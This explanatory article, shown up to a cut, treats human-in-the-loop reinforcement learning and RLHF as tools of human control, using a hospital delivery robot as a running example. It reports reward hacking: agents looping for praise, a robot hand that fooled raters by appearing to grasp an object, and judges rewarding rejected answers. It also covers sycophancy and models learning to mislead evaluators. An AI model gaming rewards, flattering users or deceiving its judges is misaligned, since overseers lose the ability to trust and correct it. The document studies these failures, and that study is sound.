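# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning and interactive machine learning as means of human control

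## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop?

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person takes part while a software agent or robot learns or runs. The person may praise or criticise what the agent has just done, pick the better of two behaviours, demonstrate the task, or take over the controls. Interactive machine learning is a related field that uses short cycles in which a user sees what a model does, corrects it, and sees the result at once. Researchers turned to such methods partly to speed up training and partly because many tasks have no obvious numerical score. Training a system with human input does not guarantee that it will stay under human control, though that is a further hope, because a person can take part in the training and still have no means of changing what the system does afterwards.

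The phrase "in the loop" has several meanings. In a flight simulator, it means a human pilot is part of the simulation. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a person is in the loop if the weapon cannot act until that person starts the action, and on the loop if the person can only abort it. Machine learning uses the phrase more loosely, for any arrangement in which a person's input changes what a system learns or does while it is learning or running.

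### A robot at a junction

A hospital robot delivering medicines might reach a junction where one route takes one minute through a ward full of patients and the other takes three minutes around it. In reinforcement learning, the software that chooses the route is called the agent. It has some information about its situation, or state (here, that it is at the junction with a delivery on board), and it selects an action, here a turn. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. In the "Introduction" chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto stress that nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to find out by trying.

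Suppose the engineers set a reward of −1 for every minute that passes before delivery, much as Sutton and Barto do for a robot in a maze in a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The reward for the first minute is the same on either route, so the routes differ only in what comes later. The action value, written Q, captures this difference because it is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. Q is −1 for the ward and −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for the way around it. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, explains that this puts more weight on the near future. With a factor of 0.9, the longer route is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. With a factor of 0, only the first minute would count, and the two turns would look equally good.

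Many algorithms use a related quantity, the advantage, which *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) defines as the action value minus the average value of the policy's own behaviour in that situation. An untrained robot that picks its route by coin toss averages −2, so going through the ward has an advantage of +1 and going around it −1. Training makes the robot choose the ward more often. Once it does so nine times in ten, its average is −1.2 and the ward's advantage is only +0.2. The advantage fell, even though the value of each route stayed the same, because it is measured against the robot's current behaviour.

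At the end of training, the robot drives through the ward on almost every trip. Nothing has malfunctioned, since the reward depends only on minutes and not on sleeping patients. Sutton and Barto describe a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. They advise that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This advice is difficult to apply in the hospital because the route looks like only a means to an engineer, but a quiet ward is part of what the nurses want achieved.

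The obvious fix is a penalty for entering the ward. A penalty of 1 changes nothing, since the route through the ward then totals −2, still better than −3 for going around. Any penalty above 2 sends the robot around, and a penalty of 5 (a total of −6) does so by a wide margin. But the robot then also goes around when the ward is empty, and when it is carrying blood for an emergency and two minutes matter, and each exception needs another number. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem, and that where people's judgements are subjective and inconsistent, a true reward may not exist at all. So researchers look for ways to get the missing information from people as the system learns.

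### What a person can put in

The most direct input is a label, which gives the correct answer for a described situation, such as "go around" for a particular junction at night. A label settles that case, but someone has to know the answer. Sutton and Barto doubt that people can usually supply examples that are both correct and representative of every situation an agent will meet.

Evaluative feedback requires less of the person. Suppose a nurse presses a thumbs-down button after the robot has crossed the ward. The press is evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't show whether the problem was the turn, the speed or the noise, or what would have been better. It also isn't a measurement of reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations.

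In a comparison, the nurse watches two recorded trips and picks the better one. The choice shows which trip is preferable but not by how much, and it reveals nothing about what the two trips have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which a robot walks to a goal past a rug. A person who prefers the path around the rug rules out every reward under which walking on it is good. Since both paths end at the goal, the choice doesn't show whether reaching the goal matters.

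A demonstration on the same grid rules out more possibilities, because the person chose that path over all the others. In the hospital example, the nurse would steer the robot along the longer route, which takes time and some skill. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes that the person only indicate how an action should change, such as "slower" or "further left", which is easier than steering the robot and provides more information than a thumbs-down.

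In an intervention, a person takes control while the robot is running. For example, a nurse might take the controls at a ward door and drive the robot the other way. The takeover signals that what the robot was doing was unacceptable, and the nurse's driving serves as a short demonstration. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward, so the robot can learn from the takeover even if the nurse drives badly.

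Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers, also distinguish between describing what the robot should do and evaluating its behavior. A rule such as "never enter a ward at night" applies to future nights, whereas praise, criticism and comparisons usually concern things the robot has already done. The survey separates feedback that people volunteer from feedback they give on request. When feedback is voluntary, a system may treat silence as agreement, even though the nurse may only have been busy with a patient.

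Jeon and colleagues show that one formula can cover most of these inputs. It treats each as a choice *c* from a set of options, and makes an option more probable the higher the reward *r* of the behaviour it stands for:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum taken over all the options c′.

The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. Say the nurse's true rewards are −6 for going through the ward and −3 for going around it. The formula then gives a 95% chance that the nurse prefers going around at β = 1, but only 57% at β = 0.1. The learner works backwards from the observed choice to the rewards that would make it likely. The weak point is that the designer has to guess which options the person had, except when the person makes an explicit comparison. If a nurse leads the robot through the ward because a trolley blocks the other corridor, and the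 learner assumes that both corridors were open, it will infer that the nurse prefers going through the ward.

### Teaching the robot and merely stopping it

Suppose the robot must ask for approval on a tablet before it enters the ward. The nurse refuses, and the robot goes around. If the software does nothing more with the refusal, the policy doesn't change, and tomorrow night the robot will be just as likely to make the same request. Approval of this sort governs one action at a time, and only while somebody is there to answer. Input used in training also changes the probabilities on later trips, including those that nobody watches. Unlike a refusal that only blocks an action, it can have side effects, because the agent may generalise from one refusal to this door, to every ward or to every night shift, and the nurse cannot easily tell which.

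The same physical act can change only what a robot does, or also what it learns about a person's preferences. People have long been able to push a robot's arm aside, but Jeon and colleagues note that in most work on such corrections, the push changed the robot's motion but not its reward function. They argue that a robot should learn even from being switched off. A person who presses the off switch could have done nothing, so they have in effect chosen to have the robot stand still from then on rather than continue as planned. If the nurse presses the switch at the ward door, that is evidence that standing in the corridor is better than crossing the ward. This evidence is weak because it does not show that the longer route is any good, and it is misleading if the nurse was reacting to a wet floor.

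### Who directs the learning

Whether a correction reaches the learner depends on who chooses what the person comments on. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) divide the field by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system controls it by choosing which cases to ask about, such as a night trip with a half-blocked corridor, and the nurse answers. This saves the nurse's time, but if the system selects cases by uncertainty and is confident but wrong about something on the ward, it may never ask about it.

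In interactive machine learning, the person and the model share control. A ward manager might see a map of the routes a hospital robot is most likely to take, mark one as bad, watch the map change and mark another. In machine teaching, a person who knows the subject controls the process, choosing the examples and deciding when training is complete. This assumes that the person can tell what the model has yet to learn.

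Much robot training today fits none of these well. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* argues that the focus on having robots learn in isolation from massive collections of recorded demonstrations has overshadowed work in which people and robots interact. People who record demonstrations choose the training data but have no occasion to respond to the robot's resulting behavior. Other work keeps the interaction but shifts decisions to a machine. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learned agent decides when to interrupt the robot, what corrective action to take and when to hand control back, though the human operator can still take over as a safety backstop.

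### When people take part

A person's influence also depends on the stage at which it comes. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four phases, any of which a project may repeat:

- In **development**, machine-learning specialists define the problem: what the robot can sense, which actions it has and what earns reward. The −1 per minute dates from here.
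- In **learning**, people who know the field give feedback, advice and demonstrations, and may forbid certain actions outright.
- In **evaluation**, such experts test the result and decide whether to release it, train it further or go back and redefine the problem.
- In **deployment**, customers and users decide where and how to use the robot, while the developers decide whether to freeze its policy, retrain it when the hospital changes or let it go on learning, which reopens every earlier check.

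From this they argue that all reinforcement learning is "fundamentally" a human-in-the-loop paradigm, even when the agent ends up working alone, because people's choices and biases are built into every problem it solves. This is right about where behaviour comes from, since the robot crosses the ward because somebody chose to count minutes, but it leaves out nearly everything that matters about control. An engineer who set the reward two years ago and has since changed jobs is "in the loop" in this sense, and so is the nurse at the ward door, although only the nurse can see the problem and perhaps only the engineer could have corrected it. The claim leaves open whether people can still give input after the behaviour has appeared, whose input counts, and whether its effect lasts.

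Retzlaff and colleagues separate the roles, and describe end-users as lacking the expertise to judge whether a policy is correct and appropriate. That description doesn't fit a ward nurse well. A nurse may be unable to debug a neural network, but is probably the best person in the building to judge whether a robot should come through at three in the morning.

### Control and predictability

Control is people's ability to direct a system, make corrections that last, and stop it. Each part can be tested on the robot. To test direction, the nurses give whatever input the method allows, and someone records how much they gave and counts ward crossings over the hundred trips before and the hundred after. To test whether the correction lasts, the nurses then stop giving input while the robot learns other tasks, and someone counts crossings again a month later, at this ward and at another like it.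 To test stopping, someone presses the switch at random moments, measures how far the robot travels before it halts, and repeats the trial after further training. The nurses also need a way to see whether their input helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) finds that researchers have paid far more attention to how agents learn from people than to how people can tell whether their feedback improved the policy.

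Predictability is people's ability to say beforehand what the system will do in a given situation. We can measure it by asking the nurses before each trip which way the robot will go and comparing their answers with what happens. The trial needs plenty of unusual cases, such as an empty ward, a blocked corridor or an urgent delivery. Otherwise, if the robot goes around the ward on 95 of 100 trips, a nurse who always answers "around" will be right 95% of the time without foreseeing any of the five crossings. If the policy sends the robot through the ward with probability 0.1 in some situation, nobody can expect to predict more than 90% of those trips correctly, though a nurse could still know the rate.

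A robot can be predictable but hard to control, or the reverse. If it crosses the ward every time, whatever the nurses do, it is perfectly predictable but outside their control. If it instead learns from every thumbs-down, but each one also changes its behaviour in corridors the nurse was not thinking about, the nurses can direct it at this junction but may have little idea what it will do at the next.

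## How does an agent learn from praise and criticism?

Suppose the nurse has only two buttons, thumbs up and thumbs down, for keeping the hospital robot out of the ward at night. Each press is evaluative feedback, and an algorithm has to turn it into a change in the policy. Researchers have based these algorithms on different interpretations of a press, so the same thumbs-up can make an action more likely under one algorithm and less likely under another.

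### Praise as reward

The obvious method is to count a thumbs-up as a reward of +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and let ordinary reinforcement learning maximise the total. This sometimes works. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which a trainer's button presses served as the reward, and the agent learned useful policies as long as the feedback was consistent.

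Because praise stops when the trip ends, the robot can collect more of it by not finishing. Suppose the long route takes three steps and the nurse praises each one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. But if the robot keeps taking the first step and backing up, and the nurse praises every forward step and ignores the backing up, the total approaches 5.26. A robot that maximises praise will therefore shuttle back and forth and never deliver the medicine. Even with a penalty of 0.5 for each step back, the loop is worth 2.89. A penalty of 1 would make it worth less than the trip, but people tend to praise more than they penalise. In *Reinforcement learning with human teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied untrained people teaching a simulated robot and found a bias towards positive feedback. The teachers also used the reward button to guide what the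 robot should do next, but a reward-maximising learner would credit that reward to whatever it had done last.

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues found such loops in experiments with small versions of two video games and a simulated teacher. In Frogger, where the player crosses a busy road, the agent could loop forever if praise was worth more than one point and the feedback was sparse or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost chased it away.

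Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if each equals the discounted difference between fixed scores attached to the situations before and after the action. Whatever the robot gains by stepping forward, it then loses by stepping back. A nurse pressing buttons does not calculate rewards this way, and probably does not mean to. A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet means that this was the right thing to do, not that the child should try to collect as many sweets as possible. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a virtual animal-training task to test whether people give feedback as a comment on the action or as a reward for the learner to maximise. In both of their experiments, the feedback fitted a comment better.

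### Predicting the trainer's verdict

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, doesn't keep a running total. The agent records what it did and how the trainer responded, and fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action *a* in situation *s*. It then takes the action with the highest prediction. It has no reason to back up for more praise, because it doesn't count the praise it could collect afterwards. The nurse has to do all the looking ahead, and must praise the turn that works out best in the end even if it adds two minutes now.

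Matching feedback to an action is hard because people respond after a delay. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so about 18 choices fell within that window. TAMER divides the credit among recent actions according to the probability that the feedback refers to each. If all delays from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds are equally likely, each action lasts 0.3 seconds, and the feedback comes just as an action ends, that action gets 1/6 of the credit, the one before it 1/2, and the one before that 1/3.

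*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear predictor with a neural network that could work from screen images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. Each typically gave about 1,000 feedback signals, which the program stored and reused. After seven minutes, the agents' average score had passed that of their trainers, and six of the nine people ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time. So people can train an agent to achieve results they could not demonstrate themselves, at least where a score shows what a good result is.

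The usual delay was wrong for this game, however, because the trainers waited to see how many pins fell and gave feedback two to four seconds after the throw. A window of up to four seconds worked better than a distribution concentrated on quick reactions. If the researchers had kept a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, most praise for a good throw would have gone to whatever the agent did while the ball was rolling.

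### Praise as evidence

Griffith and colleagues treat a press as a label, "right" or "wrong", that may be mistaken. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the trainer, the consistency *C*, which is the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a situation, then

P(the action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

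If the nurse's feedback is 80% reliable and the long route has two more praises than criticisms, the formula gives a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, that the long route is right. Praise is four times as likely when the action is right as when it is wrong, so two extra praises make the odds 16 to 1. With a reliability of 55%, the same two praises give only 60%, and at 50% the feedback has no effect.

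Advise runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent multiplies the two sets of probabilities. If the robot has learned from the clock to go through the ward 90% of the time, two net praises for the long route raise that route's probability from 10% to 64%. If the robot has learned to choose the ward 99.9% of the time, the same praises raise it from 0.1% to less than 2%. The nurse can still get the robot to favour the long route by pressing more often, but the more strongly the robot has learned to prefer the ward, the more feedback this takes.

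With correct feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 0 is the result of an agent learning without a teacher. An agent that used the same feedback as reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but not in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). These results are encouraging about noisy feedback, but they provide little evidence about human teachers, because the teacher was a program that had the correct action for every situation, answered without delay, and made its errors at random. A nurse who misunderstands what the robot is doing will make the same error every time, and the formula will become more confident in the wrong action with each repetition.

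Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each situation. This makes the agent more predictable, because praise at one junction cannot change what the feedback implies at another, but the nurse has to comment on every situation that matters. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the table of counts with a neural network that generalises. In simulation, this version matched or beat the alternatives on average. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends Advise to feedback from many people.

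### Praise relative to expectations

TAMER and Advise both rely on the trainer judging an action the same way regardless of how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. After every step the participant moved a slider between −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats).

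The experimenters had scripted the dogs' moves. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a long way around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the long way around. On average, people rewarded the first step of that round if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. Feedback averaged +9.8 for the formerly bad dogs, −18.3 for the alright dogs and −10.8 for the good ones.

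This is roughly how the advantage behaves, since it measures an action against the agent's current average. The advantage of a good route shrinks as the robot takes it more often, and a nurse who praises warmly at first and hardly at all later follows the same pattern. The fit isn't exact, because an alright dog that repeats itself has an advantage of about zero, yet those dogs got the harshest average feedback (the difference from the good dogs was not statistically significant). The experiment is much stronger evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour than that feedback equals the advantage.

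MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on that second idea. Standard algorithms estimate the advantage from rewards, and COACH puts the trainer's feedback *f* in its place. After action *a* in situation *s*, the policy's parameters θ change by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s),

where α is the step size, π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise that probability fastest.

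Suppose the robot has a softmax policy, which gives each route a preference number and makes the route's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. The robot goes around the ward on 20% of trips, and tonight it gets a thumbs-up for doing so. With a step size of 1, the preference for going around rises by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the preference for going through falls by 0.8. This multiplies the odds of going around by e^1.6, about 5, and raises the probability from 20% to about 55%. A second thumbs-up for going around raises it to 75%, and a third to 83%. If the robot had instead gone through the ward and got a thumbs-down, the probability of going around would have risen only to 27%. A thumbs-down for a common action changes the policy less than a thumbs-up for a rare one, but the nurse has more chances to give it.

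### The TurtleBot trials

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using +1, +4 and −1 buttons on a games controller. COACH applied each press to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and to a fading memory of the actions before it, called an eligibility trace. The trace loses half its strength in under half a second for the +1 and −1 buttons, but takes almost four minutes to do so for the +4 button, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence of actions with one press.

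The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4 when it arrived. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons, and it kept forgetting what it had learned.

Researchers constructed a case in which tapering praise undid a behaviour that a robot had learned under TAMER. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses of a reward button, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so the small reward lowered that prediction below the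 one for driving forward. People naturally taper their praise once a behaviour is right. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action it follows, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

This result is strong evidence about one way control can fail, but weak evidence about other aspects of control, because the only trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked and the trials did not test whether the behaviours lasted.

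### What the convergence proofs assume

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a proof that its updates settle at a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The proof assumes that the feedback equals, on average, the action value or the advantage, so that the updates follow the slope of the total discounted reward. To give such feedback exactly, the trainer would have to see the agent's current action probabilities, but in practice the nurse guesses them from a few trips.

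Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH algorithm also ignores the discount factor, so it can settle on the wrong policy when the trainer gives other kinds of feedback. In their example, one branch is worth about 4 when the discount factor is 0 (only immediate reward counts) and about 14 when it is 1 (later rewards count fully), while the other is worth about 10 in both cases. The first branch is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH chooses it regardless. Their variant, E-COACH, shrinks later updates by the discount factor. They prove that it converges whether the trainer reports the immediate reward, says whether the action matches a target policy, or gives the advantage.

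The proof assumes a trainer who picks one of these schemes and keeps to it, so it doesn't cover a nurse who switches between them or makes mistakes. It also gives no upper limit on the number of presses required. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards because it takes only the next reward into account.

### Live feedback with neural networks

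Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to neural networks and tested it in the video game Minecraft. Two of them acted as trainers and taught an agent to walk to a gold block or patrol the edge of a room, using fewer than 100 feedback signals over 10 to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER sometimes forgot a behaviour permanently, and it could get stuck turning left and right because feedback signals given close together shared credit for opposite turns.

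Original COACH had a different problem. It occasionally gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change its behavior. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that the simple mapping from images to actions was to blame, but the update rule also contributes, because it makes a person's corrections weakest against the most settled habits. If the hospital robot crosses the ward on 99.9% of trips, a thumbs-down after a crossing changes the odds by only 0.2%, and a person can praise the long route only when the robot takes it, on about one trip in a thousand.

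Deep COACH keeps the probabilities of all actions close together and always takes the most probable one, so a few presses of the trainer's feedback buttons are enough to change what the agent does. This makes the agent easier to correct, but presumably a few mistaken presses can also change its behavior, which makes it less predictable.

Later systems aim to keep learning after the trainer has left. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a predecessor, GUIDE, that uses live ratings directly as reward and also trains a reward model on them, which replaces the person's ratings once they leave. Since people's standards drift during a session, *Pref-GUIDE* converts ratings given within a short time of each other into comparisons between behaviours. The model still learns only from the ratings the person gave, so its rating of an emergency delivery is a guess if the nurse never saw one during training.

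### When the trainer means something else

A nurse might praise the robot for slowing down at the ward door, because that is an improvement, and a week later criticise it for slowing down when it should have turned away. Under COACH, both the praise and the later criticism change the robot's behaviour as the nurse intended. Under Advise, two praises and two criticisms cancel out, and the estimated probability that slowing down is right returns to 50%. Advise and TAMER work well with a colleague who keeps pressing thumbs up after every correct trip. Under COACH, the same presses gradually make the robot almost certain to repeat what it did, so the behaviour is hard to change if the hospital later moves the ward.

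Neither nurse has done anything wrong, but how well each can direct the robot depends on how closely the algorithm's built-in assumption matches what that nurse means by praise. Both kinds of trainer exist. Zhang and colleagues report that some people mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others mostly punish, and some hardly respond, and that experience of training pets affects the style. The meaning of silence varies too. In one experiment they describe, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them whether the agent would take it as approval or disapproval, and the agent did well only if its interpretation changed to match. A hospital could give its nurses such instructions before the first night, but it would be harder to stop them from expecting more of the robot as it improves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents might work out each trainer's style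 during training. This would let the nurse teach naturally, but the robot's behaviour would then depend on one more guess about what the nurse means.

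## What does a system learn when people compare its behaviours?

The meaning of a thumbs-up depends on what the nurse expected of the robot. A comparison avoids much of this problem, because the nurse only has to pick the better of two trips. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would judge a behaviour. The robot then trains on the model's predictions, so a few hundred answers from the nurse can support thousands of hours of practice.

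### From choices to a reward

The robot first makes some trips. The program shows the nurse two short clips from these trips and records which one she prefers. A neural network learns to predict her choices by giving each moment of a trip a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to increase the total of these numbers. The robot makes new trips, and the nurse compares clips from those too.

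The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(A) is the total predicted reward in clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β set to 1. Suppose the model gives the trip around the ward a total of 2 and the trip through it a total of 1. The formula predicts that the nurse will prefer going around 73% of the time, since e² / (e² + e) = 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and a difference of 0 would give 50%.

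To fit the model, the program computes a penalty for each choice, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the trip the nurse picked. If she picks the trip around the ward, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks the other, it is 1.31, and the program shifts the network's numbers to make that choice more probable. The numbers for similar trips shift as well, so one answer can affect trips that nobody has compared.

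The formula estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose one option. If 73 of 100 nurses slightly prefer the quick route and the other 27 think it is dangerous, the quick route still gets a reward 1 higher than the alternative.

### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, made the method widely known. The researchers tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared clips lasting one to two seconds, usually answering within five seconds.

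With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in the games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers ran each task only once with human feedback, and one of them supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks, so the small differences between tasks mean little.

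People also used the method to teach behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. This is good evidence that comparisons let people direct a system towards something they can recognise but cannot demonstrate or define.

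People could direct the agent only while they kept comparing its behaviours. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips showed only unskilled play, so they held no information about what a skilled player should do next.

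### Language models, and who does the judging now

Developers use the same procedure to train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The "situation" is a user's request and the "behaviour" is a written answer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the usual steps in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Developers first train the model on example answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second language model that outputs a single score learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to write answers that receive higher scores.

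Most developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r − λ · log(π / π₀),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the trained model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and λ sets how much change costs. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3λ. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.

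Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others in current use. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric (a list of explicit criteria), and a language model scores the answer on each criterion. *C2* (2026) notes that most rubrics come from human annotators or commercial AI models. It also notes that the leading reward models now reason through a comparison before picking a winner.

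People can be several steps removed from the result. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge learns to score from the median mark that several leading AI models give on each criterion. A rubric gives people more direct control than a reward model does, because they can read it, find the line that causes trouble and change it. But the judge may apply that line badly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a stronger panel that scores the same answers on the same rubrics, to isolate cases where the judge rewards answers that the panel rejects. If no person reads the answers, a developer may notice such cases only by running such a panel.

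### When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to stop in front of it instead. From the camera's angle, the hand seemed to be gripping the object, and the people comparing the clips approved. The reward model predicted their choices correctly, but the people had misjudged what they saw.

A reward model can also mispredict what people prefer. It learns from a limited set of comparisons, and the policy is trained to produce whatever scores highly, including behaviours that the model overrates because nobody judged anything like them. Past some point, more training raises the score but lowers the real quality, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

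In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when language models are optimised too far against a learned reward model. Paying people for so many judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

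They used two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)
- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

Here α measures the early gain, and β (unrelated to the β in Jeon and colleagues' formula) measures how fast the gain erodes. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-n rises to 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It then falls to zero at d = 4 and is negative after that, while the small model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

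Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline or made it milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A language model five times as large reached its peak at almost the same distance from its starting point.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline by itself. If half the variation in its scores is normally distributed noise, half of any apparent gain is still real, so the gold score should still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among those the gold model compared, the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

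The curves are regular enough to make over-optimisation predictable in the laboratory, but a hospital or a company has no gold score to plot. The score it can see keeps rising, so it has to stop and ask people again to find out whether quality has passed its peak. Over-optimisation also occurs in some methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same reinforcement-learning curve fits them well, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

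### How a small bias becomes flattery

Gao's gold model was right by definition, but human judges have biases, and training can amplify them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

When a system is trained with a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 60% of comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then earns about 0.4 more reward. With λ = 1, training raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 27%. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.2, the same rater preference raises it to 65%.

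If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to multiply and the rate of agreement stays low. Shapira and colleagues also show that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the rate under strong training, even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and correcting were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

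### Do trained models fool their judges?

Training that taught models to make wrong answers look right would be worse than training that taught them to flatter, since a flattering answer may be easy to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens, using paid evaluators on two tasks.

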